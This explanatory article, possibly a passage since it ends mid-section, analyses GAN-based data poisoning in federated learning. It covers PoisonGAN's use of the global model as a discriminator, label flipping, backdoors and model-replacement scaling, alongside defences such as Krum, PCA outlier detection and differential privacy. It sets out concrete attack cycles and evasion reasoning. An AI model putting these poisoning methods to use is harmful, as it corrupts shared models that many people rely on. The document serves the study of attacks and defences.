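# GAN-generated poisoned samples in federated learning: the global model as discriminator, and the trade-off between attack success and concealment

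## Federated learning, data poisoning and generative adversarial networks

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leave the people or organisations holding them. A coordinating server sends the current model to many participants, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own private data and sends back the result, and the server merges the results into a new shared model. Phone keyboards are a typical use, because what people type is good training material for word prediction but includes private information such as passwords.

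The server never receives the clients' data, so it cannot check them directly. In data poisoning, a malicious client trains on false data and passes the damage on to everyone through the shared model. Crude false data, such as pictures of dogs labelled "cat", recognisably alter the model that the client returns. Several research groups have therefore tried making the false data with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that together learn to produce synthetic samples resembling a real dataset. The attacker hopes that poisoned data resembling clean data will produce a local model resembling an honest client's. All of these attacks raise the question of how well this works and how much damage the attacker gives up for it.

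### One round of federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning under that name and described it as a series of rounds. At the start of a round the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the global model, which is simply the current list of parameters. Each selected client makes one or more training passes over its own data, starting from those parameters, and ends up with a slightly different list, its local model. (The difference between the two lists is the client's update. Uploading one or the other amounts to the same thing, since the server already has the global model.) The server then replaces the global model with an average of the uploads, giving more weight to clients with more data:

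$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k\in S_t}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w^{k}_{t+1}$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of clients sampled in round $t$, $w^k_{t+1}$ is the local model of client $k$, $n_k$ is the number of samples client $k$ holds, and $n$ is the total number of samples held by the clients in $S_t$. This rule, called federated averaging (FedAvg), is still the usual starting point for attack experiments.

McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging neural networks parameter by parameter gives a useful model. They trained pairs of digit classifiers, each member of a pair on a different 600 images, and averaged each pair. The average did much better on the full training set than either parent when the two had started from the same parameters, but it was bad when they had started from different random ones. Every round of FedAvg starts all clients from the same global model, so it meets the condition under which averaging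 worked. This also helps the poisoner, because whatever a malicious client's copy has learned survives the averaging in diluted form.

The server holds every upload in full, can compare uploads over time, and may have its own test set for measuring the global model's accuracy. It does not have the training samples, the labels or any record of how a client trained, and it relies on the client to report even $n_k$. Uploads can leak some information about the data. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple word-count model, where the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words someone typed. Such leakage is a privacy concern, but it does little to help the server check how a client trained. Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp (2025), in *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning*, point out that clients receive the intermediate global model at the start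 of every round, and that a malicious client can use it to design a more sophisticated attack.

*A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2024) simulates 60 clients, from which the server samples 10 per round. If 12 of the 60 clients were malicious (20%), an average of $10 \times 12/60 = 2$ uploads per round would come from malicious clients. If all clients also hold equal amounts of data, each upload has a weight of one tenth, so when both poisoned models shift a parameter by $\delta$, averaging dilutes the shift to $0.2\,\delta$ in the global model. In the next round, the honest clients start from the shifted model and tend to pull it back.

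Two malicious clients per round is only the average, though. When ten clients are drawn at random from this pool, about 9% of rounds have no malicious client and about 10% have four or more. This variation affects measured results. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) ran 50 clients with five per round and poisoned one class of images. They measured recall, the share of the attacked class's test images that the model gets right. When the last round included at least one malicious client, recall was 12 percentage points lower than when it included none on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing.

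### Data poisoning, model poisoning and label flipping

An attacker who controls a client can interfere at two points. Data poisoning corrupts the training data but leaves the training process unchanged. Model poisoning alters the uploaded parameters directly, for example by scaling them up to give them more weight in the average. Model poisoning gives finer control, but the attacker has to tamper with the training software, and Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PoiCGAN*, argue that it is also easier for a server to detect. Tolpegin and colleagues add that flipping labels, a form of data poisoning, requires no knowledge of the model or the training process, so a non-expert can do it. The two categories overlap because the server receives only parameters in either case, and Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, treat data poisoning as another way of producing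 a malicious update.

Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify one class (the source class) as another (the target class) while affecting other classes as little as possible, which helps conceal the attack.

Label flipping is the simplest form of data poisoning and can be untargeted or targeted. Mapakshi and colleagues use an untargeted version that moves each label up by one, so that a 3 becomes a 4 and the last class becomes the first. In a targeted version by Tolpegin and colleagues, malicious clients label all their dog pictures "cat" without changing the pictures. People who poison centrally collected datasets often have to avoid wrong labels, because somebody might inspect the data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, notes that this constraint disappears in federated learning,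 where the victim cannot see the attacker's data.

The damage depends heavily on the share of malicious clients. For the dog-to-cat attack on CIFAR-10, Tolpegin and colleagues found that recall of the dog class fell by 3 points when 4% of clients were malicious, by 8 points at 10%, by 25 at 20% and by 69 at 40%, when the model recognised no dogs at all. Even at 40%, overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%, so someone monitoring that figure alone would have seen only a slightly worse model.

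The uploaded parameters are more revealing, because every label-flipping client pushes the same small group of weights in the last layer in the same wrong direction, round after round. A classifier's last layer has one output node per class, each with its own weights. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, a training step moves the weights of the "dog" node by an amount proportional to $(y-p)\,h$, where $h$ is the vector of features that reach the last layer, $p$ is the probability that the network currently assigns to "dog", and $y$ is 1 if the label is "dog" and 0 otherwise. For an honest client with a dog picture, $y-p$ is positive and the weights move towards $h$, but for a client that has relabelled the picture, $y-p$ is negative and they move away from $h$.

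Tolpegin and colleagues built a defence on this. The server takes from each update only the parameters attached to the output node of the suspected source class, rescales them to zero mean and unit variance, and reduces them to two dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which a cloud of points is most spread out:

$$v_1=\arg\max_{\|v\|=1}\sum_i \big(v\cdot(\theta_i-\bar\theta)\big)^2$$

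where $\theta_i$ is the list of parameters from one upload and $\bar\theta$ is the mean of all the lists. PCA then finds the most spread-out direction at right angles to $v_1$, and replaces each point by its two coordinates along these directions. Applied to whole models, it turns a network with more than a million parameters into a dot on a flat plot. If the malicious clients share a deviation that is large next to ordinary variation, one of the two directions will tend to line up with it, and the dots fall into separate groups. That happened in the experiments of Tolpegin and colleagues even at a malicious share of 2%. The server doesn't have to know the source class beforehand, since it can run the procedure once for every class.

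### Measuring damage and concealment

For a targeted attack the usual measure of damage is the attack success rate (ASR). Liu and colleagues define it as the share of source-class test samples that the global model assigns to the target class:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{N_{s\to t}}{N_s}$$

A model misclassifies some images even without an attack. Tolpegin and colleagues' clean CIFAR-10 model classified 200 of the 1,000 dogs in the test set as cats, but only 16 of the 1,000 aeroplanes as birds. An attacker targeting these pairs therefore starts from misclassification rates of 20% and 1.6%, respectively.

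A suitable measure for untargeted attacks is the accuracy drop, which is the global model's test accuracy without the attack minus its test accuracy with it. In a 60-client simulation by Sun and colleagues, with a malicious share of 20% and data spread evenly over the clients, flipping the labels of one class lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.28% to 73.86%, a drop of 2.42 points.

Concealment is harder to pin down. Sun and colleagues and Liu and colleagues use the same recipe. They project the local models of a round onto two dimensions with PCA, average the dots of the honest clients into one centroid $u$ and those of the malicious clients into another, $u^{p}$, and take the inverse of the distance between them:

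$$S=\frac{1}{\|u-u^{p}\|}$$

Centroids four units apart give a value of 0.25 and centroids half a unit apart give 2, so a higher value means a better-hidden attack. Only the experimenter can compute this number, because a real server doesn't know which clients are malicious. The scale depends on the model and the projection, so a value means little unless it is compared with another from the same set-up.

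### Outlier detection and robust aggregation

To guard against malicious clients, a server can use outlier detection to drop uploads that don't fit with the rest. Mapakshi and colleagues list several methods, including a common one that fits an ellipse around most of the uploads and discards those outside it. The server can also use robust aggregation, which replaces the average with a combining rule that limits how far outlying uploads can move the result.

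Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) showed in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single malicious client who knows the other uploads can make any fixed weighted average equal any vector. The client subtracts the others' weighted contributions from the desired result, divides by its own weight, and uploads that. The paper replaces the average with Krum, which scores each upload by the sum of squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, where $n$ is the number of uploads and $f$ the number of malicious ones that the server wants to tolerate. The server then uses the upload with the lowest score and discards the others. The score ignores distant uploads because colluding attackers could otherwise send a few extreme vectors to shift the mean of all the uploads, and then place one more upload at that mean, where it would get the lowest score.

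With ten uploads and $f=2$, Krum scores each upload against its six nearest neighbours. Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee requires $2f+2<n$, so with ten uploads it covers at most three malicious ones. In the 60-client example, the random draw includes more than three in about one round in ten. The proof also assumes that honest uploads vary little relative to the true gradient and come from the same distribution (IID). McMahan and colleagues, however, list non-IID data as a defining property of federated learning, because one person's phone is not representative of everyone's.

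In practice people tend to prefer MultiKrum, which averages the $m$ best-scoring uploads instead of keeping one. Bareilles and colleagues gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, and their paper also gives a lower bound on the worst-case error of any such rule. Let $V$ be the average squared distance of the honest uploads from their own mean. If $f$ of the $n$ uploads are malicious, some arrangement of uploads puts the rule's output at a squared distance of at least $V f/(n-2f)$ from that mean. For ten uploads, two of them malicious, this is $V/3$. Robust aggregation therefore always leaves the attacker some room to shift the result, and more room when the honest clients differ more. To use it, a poisoner needs local models that look like ordinary variation between clients.

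### Generative adversarial networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the GAN. Its generator $G$ turns a vector $z$ of random noise into a sample, for instance an image. Its discriminator $D$ takes a sample and outputs a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the sample is real. Training adjusts $D$ to separate real samples from generated ones, and adjusts $G$ to make $D$ fail. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the pair to police and counterfeiters. In symbols:

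$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when the discriminator gives real samples high scores, and the second is high when it gives generated samples low scores. The generator affects only the second term and is trained to lower it.

Why this should produce realistic samples takes a short argument. Hold the generator fixed and let $p_{\text{gen}}$ be the distribution of its samples. Each point $x$ contributes $p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x)+p_{\text{gen}}(x)\log(1-D(x))$ to the objective, and an expression of the form $a\log y+b\log(1-y)$ is largest at $y=a/(a+b)$. The best possible discriminator is therefore

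$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

which is near 1 where real samples dominate, near 0 where generated ones do, and exactly 1/2 where both are equally common. Now put $D^*$ back into the objective. What the generator has left to minimise is $-\log 4+2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_{\text{gen}})$, where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal. So the ideal generator reproduces the data distribution exactly, and the discriminator can do no better than output 1/2 everywhere.

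The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. Real training alternates small steps on the two networks and can fail. The best-known failure is mode collapse, in which the generator maps many different noise vectors to nearly the same output. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) distinguishes two forms. A generator of digits may never produce a 4, or it may produce 4s that all look alike. Despite twelve years of work on the problem, *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) still describes it as the central concern with adversarial training. Mode collapse is a particular concern for a poisoner because, as Sun and colleagues observed, a client that trains on similar generated samples round after round uploads local models that vary less than those of honest clients.

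A plain GAN also gives no control over what kind of sample comes out. Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, fixed this by feeding a label $y$ to both networks as an extra input:

$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x\mid y)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z\mid y)))]$$

The discriminator now scores whether $x$ is a plausible sample for the label $y$, so a realistic 7 labelled "3" should get a low score. Mirza and Osindero trained the generator and discriminator on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and could then generate digits of a chosen class. This version is more useful for poisoning a classifier, since the training data need labels and a targeted attack needs samples of one class.

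### A perfect generator makes clean data

Generating realistic samples is not enough to poison a model. Suppose a malicious client trains a perfect conditional generator, replaces its dataset with generated samples under their correct labels, and then trains as normal. The new data follow the same distribution as the old, so on average the client takes the same training steps as an honest one. There is no attack to detect because the local model is not poisoned, and the attacker has only used extra computation to do what an honest client does.

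A good generator does no harm by itself, so the attacker also has to mislabel the samples or make them imperfect. Wrong labels on realistic samples still move the weights of the output node in the wrong direction. If the labels are correct, the attacker can keep the generator short of perfection, so that the samples carry enough noise to mislead the training. Nobody inspects the images in either case, so their realism helps only to the extent that it makes the uploaded model look ordinary. Both methods work by departing from the client's true data, and a defender can look for that departure. A larger departure will usually do more damage and be easier to detect, but damage and detectability need not grow at the same rate, and any advantage that a GAN gives the attacker has to come from that difference.

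## PoisonGAN: the global model as discriminator

Training a GAN to produce handwritten 3s normally requires real 3s, which a malicious client may not have if, for example, its private data covers only the digits 5 to 9. But whenever the server selects this client, it sends the client a global model that other clients have trained on 3s. The client can then compute the probability that this model assigns to "3" for any image. PoisonGAN, an attack published in 2021, uses that probability as the discriminator's score. The idea came from privacy research, where the attacker's aim was to see other people's data, not to damage the model.

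### Imitating a class the attacker does not hold

*Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017) introduced the attack for collaborative learning, which is closely related to federated learning. Participants in collaborative learning take turns downloading the shared model, training it, and uploading some or all of the changes. In the paper's basic example, the victim has images of 3s and 1s and the attacker has only 1s, but the attacker knows that a class called "3" exists because all participants agree on the classes beforehand.

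The attacker behaves honestly until the shared model is fairly accurate. Then, on each of its turns, it copies the model it has just downloaded and trains a generator $G$ until the copy classifies the generated images as 3s. If $p_w(a\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $w$ gives to class $a$ for an image $x$, the generator's task is to minimise

$$-\mathbb{E}_z[\log p_w(a\mid G(z))]$$

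The attacker labels these imitations as an invented class $c$, trains its local model on them along with its real 1s, and uploads the result. When the victim trains next, it must train the model to distinguish its real 3s from $c$.

The false label makes the victim's uploads more informative. When the victim trains on a real 3, the last-layer step for the "3" node is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's current probability for "3". If $p$ is 0.99, the factor is only 0.01. If the imitations have lowered $p$ to 0.5, the factor is fifty times as large. Training also has to focus on whatever separates real 3s from the imitations, which is the information the generator still lacks.

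Sariyildiz, Cinbis and Ayday (2019), in *Key Protected Classification for Collaborative Learning*, observed that the false label effectively turns the system into a GAN. If we ignore every class except $a$ and $c$, then $p_w(c\mid x)=1-p_w(a\mid x)$. The victim's training raises $\log p_w(a\mid x)$ on real images, and the attacker's training raises $\log(1-p_w(a\mid G(z)))$ on generated ones. The sum of these terms is an ordinary discriminator's objective, with $p_w(a\mid x)$ in place of $D(x)$, so the victim unknowingly does the part of the discriminator's training that requires real data.

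Hitaj and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST and on the AT&T face dataset, which has ten greyscale photographs of each of 40 people. In the MNIST experiments, one participant held the digits 0 to 4, and the attacker held 5 to 9 plus the made-up class. In the largest face experiment, 40 honest participants each held the photographs of one person. The attacker held no data, but its generator produced a likeness of the targeted person. The generated faces were noisier than the digits, which the researchers attributed to the small dataset and the shared model's low accuracy.

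A passive version without the false label also worked, but the false label gave visibly sharper digits after only 50 passes through the data. The evidence in both cases is the generated images themselves, which the paper prints for the reader to judge, in several figures next to the most similar training image. In these experiments, the generator began to produce good images once the shared model's accuracy reached 80%.

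### Differential privacy and hidden class scores

Differential privacy is a possible defense against the attack. It adds random noise to whatever a participant shares, to limit what anyone can learn about any single training record. The parameter $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the guarantee. Changing one record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so a small $\varepsilon$ means strong protection and a lot of noise.

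Hitaj and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 100 and to 10 for each shared parameter. The model took longer to train, but the generator still produced good images. At 0.01, the noise stopped the shared model from learning, so the generator failed too. They concluded that differential privacy, as earlier work had applied it to collaborative learning, was "utterly futile" against the attack.

That claim is stronger than the results support. With $\varepsilon=10$ the permitted factor is about 22,000, which guarantees almost nothing, and the paper acknowledges that the effect of such large values is questionable. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ the factor is 1.01. The paper reports no results for the thousandfold range in between, where a model might learn something useful while giving a generator less information.

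Their argument from principle is stronger. This kind of differential privacy hides individual records, but the attack extracts what a class looks like in general. Any model that can recognise 3s must contain some of that information, however well it hides whose 3s it learned from. A stricter form hides each participant's entire contribution, which would protect a participant who holds a whole class. Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) tried that form in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, but the shared model failed to converge because the method needs thousands of participants and they had far fewer.

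Sariyildiz and colleagues stopped the attack in a different way, by removing the class scores. Their shared model outputs a list of numbers describing the image, and each participant keeps a random secret key for every class it holds. To classify an image, the participant measures how closely the model's output aligns with each of its keys. An attacker without the key for "3" cannot compute a score for "3", so its generator has nothing to maximise, and if the keys are long enough, guessing one at random has no realistic chance of success. The scheme worked on both MNIST and the same set of faces. However, a participant can recognise only the classes for which it has a key, so the scheme is unsuitable when federated learning is meant to give every client a model that recognises all classes.

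### Typical images and actual records

Melis and colleagues objected to calling the attack a reconstruction of private data. The generator produces a typical member of a class, which resembles the training images only if all members of the class look alike, as handwritten 9s or photographs of one person do. When Melis and colleagues ran a GAN attack on a gender classifier, the images for the class "female" showed a generic female face and did not reveal whether a specific woman's photograph had been in the training data. They add that the original results do not show that the GAN can distinguish a training image from any other image of the same class. A close match with the nearest training digit is therefore weak evidence of a leak, because an imitation 9 will be close to almost any 9.

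They also pointed out that the active attack assumes a single participant holds all the data for the attacked class, and they knew of no real deployment where this was true. The 2020 survey *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* repeats this criticism and adds that training a GAN takes a lot of computing power, which makes the attack less suitable when the participants are consumer devices.

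These objections are serious for a privacy attack but much less so for poisoning. A poisoner doesn't need anyone's real records, and a generated, typical-looking 3 with the wrong label may do as much damage as a mislabelled real one. If many clients hold 3s, the global model will also represent the class better, but the poisoner then probably has some real 3s too, and could flip their labels instead of generating samples.

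### From imitation to poisoning

*Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning using Generative Adversarial Nets* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) adapted the method to poisoning. The attacker at first acts as an honest client while training a GAN to imitate typical samples that only other clients hold. It then gives the generated samples a wrong label, trains on them, scales up the resulting update and uploads it. Hitaj's attacker invented a new class for its imitations and could leave the existing classes more or less intact, whereas Zhang's attacker gives them the label of an existing class, so the model learns, for example, to classify 3s as 8s.

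The full paper is closed access. The only result in its abstract is that the global model reached more than 80% accuracy on both the poisoning task and the main task. "Accuracy on the poisoning task" presumably means the attack success rate, the share of attacked samples that received the attacker's label. The result shows that the attack can work, but the abstract doesn't give a clean model's accuracy or any detection rate, so there is little evidence of how much the attack harms the main task and none of how well it is concealed. *From Distributed Machine Learning To Federated Learning* (2020), a survey, reports that the damage stayed within the attacked class.

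Two years later the same group published a fuller version, *PoisonGAN* (2021), which is also closed access. Its abstract presents the data generation as a method in its own right, called Data_Gen, which relies mainly on the parameters of successive global models to regenerate the victims' samples. Put together, the two papers describe the following cycle:

1. The malicious client copies the newly received global model into its discriminator.
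2. It trains the generator until the discriminator assigns the generated samples to the source class.
3. It labels those samples as the target class.
4. It trains its local model on them.
5. It scales up the update and uploads it.

The PoisonGAN paper tests the cycle with label flipping and with a backdoor, an attack that makes the model give a chosen answer whenever the input contains a hidden trigger and behave normally otherwise. The abstract describes both as effective and emphasises that Data_Gen reduces the assumptions an attack has to make. PoisonGAN's attacker can generate the source-class samples that ordinary label flipping requires the attacker to have already.

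In practice, the attacker can update the discriminator only in rounds when the server selects a malicious client. In the earlier example with 60 clients, a lone attacker would receive the global model about once every six rounds, while 12 colluding clients could keep their discriminator almost up to date.

The 2019 design trains the generator before it starts poisoning, which makes sense because a successful attack makes the global model a worse guide for the generator. If the global model classifies most real 3s as 8s, a typical 3 gets a low score for "3". A generator that kept maximising that score would drift towards untypical 3s, or towards images that are not 3s at all. An attacker that copies the global model into its discriminator every round therefore relies on a model it is also corrupting, and may do better to keep a copy from before the attack.

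### Scaling the update

Averaging dilutes a malicious upload, and scaling reverses the dilution. Suppose the server averages $m$ uploads with equal weight, and a single attacker wants the next global model to be $X$, a model that it has trained on poisoned data. It uploads $w_t+\gamma(X-w_t)$, where $w_t$ is the current global model and $\gamma$ is the scaling factor. With $\Delta_k$ for the update of honest client $k$, the server's average comes to

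$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\frac{\gamma}{m}(X-w_t)+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k\ \text{honest}}\Delta_k$$

If $\gamma=m$, the first two terms add up to exactly $X$. Late in training the honest updates are small and partly cancel out, so the last term is small and one client in effect overwrites the global model in a single round. People call this model replacement. It gives the attacker nearly as much control as in Blanchard and colleagues' proof, but the attacker only needs to guess how many other uploads there are, without seeing them.

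*CARVY-FL* (2026) still treats a backdoor combined with model replacement as the main threat its defence must withstand, because such an attack barely affects ordinary performance and is therefore hard to detect.

The attack is difficult to detect from the accuracy of the global model, but the scaled upload itself is easier to detect. Suppose one of ten uploads is scaled by $\gamma=10$, and that before scaling all ten updates have the same length $r$ and point in unrelated directions. Two honest uploads are then about $1.4r$ apart, while the scaled one is about $10r$ from every honest one. Krum, set to tolerate two malicious uploads, would give each honest upload a score of $12r^2$ and the scaled upload a score of $606r^2$, and so would never choose the scaled one. The server could also cap the length of every update, which requires no comparison between clients and would remove most of what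 the attacker gained by scaling.

Scaling therefore works against the reason for using a GAN. Realistic images might help keep the poisoned update close to an honest one, but scaling by ten multiplies any remaining difference by ten. Scaling also makes it hard to tell how much of the 80% in the 2019 abstract is due to the GAN, because the attacker used both.

PoisonGAN also has features of both data poisoning and model poisoning. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) describes the combination of GAN and scaling under poisoned samples, whereas another survey, *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), treats GANs as a tool for both kinds of attack. The second classification is better here because a client that only corrupts its data and then trains normally cannot multiply its update by ten.

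### Why a classifier can stand in for a discriminator

In a GAN, the discriminator scores samples and provides the gradients that show how to change them to get a better score. Any client can use the global model for both purposes. Because the client has all the model's parameters, it can backpropagate the score for the class "3" to the pixels of an image and find which changes would raise that score. Training uses the same method to find changes to the parameters.

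The global model also contains information from other clients about classes for which the attacker has no data. An ordinary GAN trained on the attacker's own dataset could not learn this. Honest clients keep improving the information by making the model more accurate. Hitaj and colleagues stress that the attack depends only on this accuracy and does not require seeing other participants' uploads. They therefore expected it to succeed even under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined result to the server, though they had not tested this. Secure aggregation might even help a poisoner, because the server cannot look for outliers among uploads it cannot see. The server also holds the global model and can train its own generator against it.

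Sariyildiz and colleagues note another similarity with ordinary GANs: the generator and the classifier improve together. Early in training, the classifier is not yet confident about everything, and its gradients are still useful for training the generator. An attacker who waits for the finished model loses this advantage. In an experiment on MNIST, Hitaj and colleagues compared their GAN with model inversion, an older attack that adjusts an image directly to raise a class score after training has ended. Model inversion failed to produce clear digits from a convolutional network (the usual type of network for images), while the GAN succeeded. The comparison is weak evidence about an attacker without data, though, because they gave both methods access to the whole dataset.

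### Where the substitution fails

The score that a classifier gives is the answer to a different question from the one a discriminator answers. By Bayes' rule, an ideal classifier outputs

$$p(a\mid x)=\frac{\pi_a\,p(x\mid a)}{\sum_k \pi_k\,p(x\mid k)}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of class $k$ in the data and $p(x\mid k)$ is how likely the image $x$ is among members of that class. Only the ratio matters. Imagine a strange smear that one writer in a billion might produce when writing a 3, and that is a thousand times less likely to come from all the other digits together. With equal class shares it gets a score of about 99.9% for "3", as high as a neat, ordinary 3. An ideal discriminator compares $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ with $p_{\text{gen}}(x)$, so it would mark the smear down as soon as the generator produced it more often than real writers do.

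Real classifiers are worse than the ideal one because nobody trains them on images that belong to no class. Hitaj and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which classifiers labeled slightly altered pictures of a school bus and a dog "ostrich" and a random-looking image "airplane". Their made-up class $c$ partly fixes this, because training the shared model to put generated images into $c$ lowers the scores of unnatural ones. In the 2019 design, the attacker behaves honestly while its generator trains, so it adds no generated images to the shared training and gets no such correction. Once it starts uploading poisoned models, the wrong label can partly serve as $c$, but by then the attack is also corrupting the scores.

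Unnatural images are a problem for the poisoner because the attack has to carry over to real images. Training on a relabelled generated 3 pushes the weights of the "3" node away from that image's feature vector $h$. For a real 3 with features $h'$, this lowers the score for "3" by an amount proportional to the inner product $h\cdot h'$. If the generated image scores highly mostly because of features that real 3s lack, the inner product is small and the attack has little effect on real 3s.

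The generator's objective also doesn't reward variety. If one image scores 99.9%, the generator can produce it for every $z$ and have almost nothing left to minimise. An ordinary discriminator would learn to reject that image, but the classifier here can't because it stays fixed while the generator trains. This is mode collapse, and it is likely to be worse here than in a normal GAN. It risks exposing the attack and also makes it less effective, because the poison covers only one way of writing a 3.

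In early rounds, the global model is not accurate enough to guide the generator. The 80% accuracy threshold that Hitaj and colleagues noticed came from MNIST, an easy dataset. On CIFAR-10, even Tolpegin and colleagues' fully trained clean model fell just short of 80%, so if a similar threshold applied there, the generator would never get good guidance. CIFAR-10 classes are also far more varied than digits, and a generator trained to raise the model's score for "dog" may well produce something like the generic face that Melis and colleagues got for "female". It is unclear how well PoisonGAN's method works on such data, because the clearest demonstrations of this kind of generation used digits and faces.

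### An attack or a form of data augmentation

Later researchers disagree about what PoisonGAN's generator contributes. Liu and colleagues write that the global model guides the generator to learn the features of local data and produce poisoned samples that resemble the originals. They discuss it in a passage on clean-label attacks, in which the labels are correct and the harm comes from changes to the images. That placement is hard to reconcile with the PoisonGAN abstract, which lists label flipping as one of the two attacks it tested.

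In *A GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack Against Federated Learning Systems and Its Countermeasure* (2024), which introduced a rival attack called VagueGAN, Sun and colleagues instead describe PoisonGAN as a data augmentation method, which supplies additional training samples. In their view, the generated samples are harmless until the attacker relabels them, and the actual attack is label flipping. When they ran label flipping with and without PoisonGAN, the generated samples added very little damage.

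The mechanism supports Sun and colleagues. Training pushes the generator to produce samples that the global model confidently places in the source class. With that label, the samples would hardly change the model, since the factor $1-p$ would be close to zero. Once the attacker relabels them, they produce a large update because the model was so confident in the source class.

This also means PoisonGAN should be about as visible as label flipping. The more closely the generated samples match real ones, the more closely the resulting update matches one from label flipping, including the shared deviation in the source-class weights that exposed the malicious clients in the work of Tolpegin and colleagues. In the design that Zhang and colleagues describe, the generator makes data samples, and no part of its training compares the poisoned update with an honest one. *On the Security and Privacy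 of Federated Learning* describes the generator differently, as refining malicious updates until they look benign.

Still, the generator does more than "only data augmentation" for an attacker that lacks the source class. A client with no 3s cannot flip their labels, so it needs the generator to carry out the attack at all. The re-run by Sun and colleagues fairly tests whether generated samples improve on label flipping, but if the malicious clients already held the source class, it doesn't test how much the generator helps clients that lack it. Hao, Hussain and colleagues (2024) make a similar case for their own attack in *GAN-Based Privacy Abuse Attack on Federated Learning in IoT Networks*. They object that security evaluations usually assume an attacker who knows the data distribution, and they use a GAN to imitate the other participants' data before poisoning. They report success on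 MNIST and on network traffic from internet-connected devices.

### A test with missing digits

Mapakshi and colleagues tested roughly this situation in 2025. Each client held only seven of the ten MNIST digits, and a quarter of the clients were malicious. The malicious clients used a conditional GAN to generate the digits they lacked and labelled them as digits they had. The paper does not state that the global model served as the discriminator, so the experiment tests poisoning with relabelled generated digits rather than PoisonGAN itself. Training lasted ten rounds, and the attack ran either in every round or only in three rounds in the middle.

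The authors ran the experiment on eight types of model, and also tried ordinary label flipping with the same share of malicious clients. The test accuracies for five of the models, in per cent, were:

| Model | No attack | Label flipping, all rounds | GAN attack, all rounds | GAN attack, middle rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional network | 94.49 | 88.05 | 91.73 | 90.78 |
| LSTM (a network for sequences) | 97.20 | 96.56 | 96.04 | 96.22 |
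| Logistic regression | 86.83 | 61.87 | 86.61 | 86.86 |
| Random forest | 77.70 | 72.40 | 55.11 | 58.34 |
| XGBoost | 85.25 | 79.75 | 83.25 | 71.07 |

Mapakshi and colleagues called the GAN attack "surprisingly weak", and it was weak against the neural networks and logistic regression. The convolutional network lost less than three points when the attack ran throughout, compared with more than six for label flipping. Outlier detection made almost no difference in most cases, but there was little damage to prevent.

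Even these small losses may overstate the effect of the poison. The paper uses the same "no attack" figures in all of its experiments, although only the GAN experiment restricted clients to seven digits, and missing classes can lower accuracy even without an attack. The results of attacks limited to the three middle rounds also suggest this. After label flipping, the convolutional network recovered to 93.91%, close to its clean accuracy. After the GAN attack, it finished at 90.78%, lower than when the attack ran for ten rounds. It is hard to explain why poison would do more harm in three rounds than in ten, but classes missing from the start would lower accuracy about equally in both cases.

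Performance fell much more for the random forest and XGBoost, which both consist of many decision trees. The server pools the trees from all clients into one large model instead of averaging parameters, so a tree that a client has grown on false data stays in the global model undiluted. The authors conclude that tree-based models are vulnerable to synthetic adversarial data. But pooling cannot be the whole explanation, because label flipping went through the same process and lowered the random forest's performance by only about five points, against more than 22 for the GAN attack. A run with seven digits per client and no malicious clients would show how much of the loss the uneven data caused.

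## Poisoning by clients with little or no data

A GAN normally learns from thousands of images, but a single client may hold fewer than a hundred. PoisonGAN's attacker avoids this problem by using the global model as the discriminator, but has to wait until that model is accurate. In one 2023 paper, malicious clients pool their images to train a shared GAN. In another from the same year, the attacker has no images and trains on artificial samples that don't have to look like anything recognizable.

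### Pooling images to train one GAN

*GAN-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks and Their Mitigation in Federated Learning Systems* (Psychogyios, Velivassaki and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on a classifier that labels photographs of grapevine leaves as healthy or as having black rot, leaf blight or Esca. A single attacker controls 30% of the clients and pools their images. The whole dataset has 4,639 images, so the attacker gets about 1,400 at most, of which about 320 show leaf blight. The attacker can add images to these clients' datasets but cannot change the existing ones or tamper with the training software. The GAN is ready before federated training starts, so the attack can begin in the first round.

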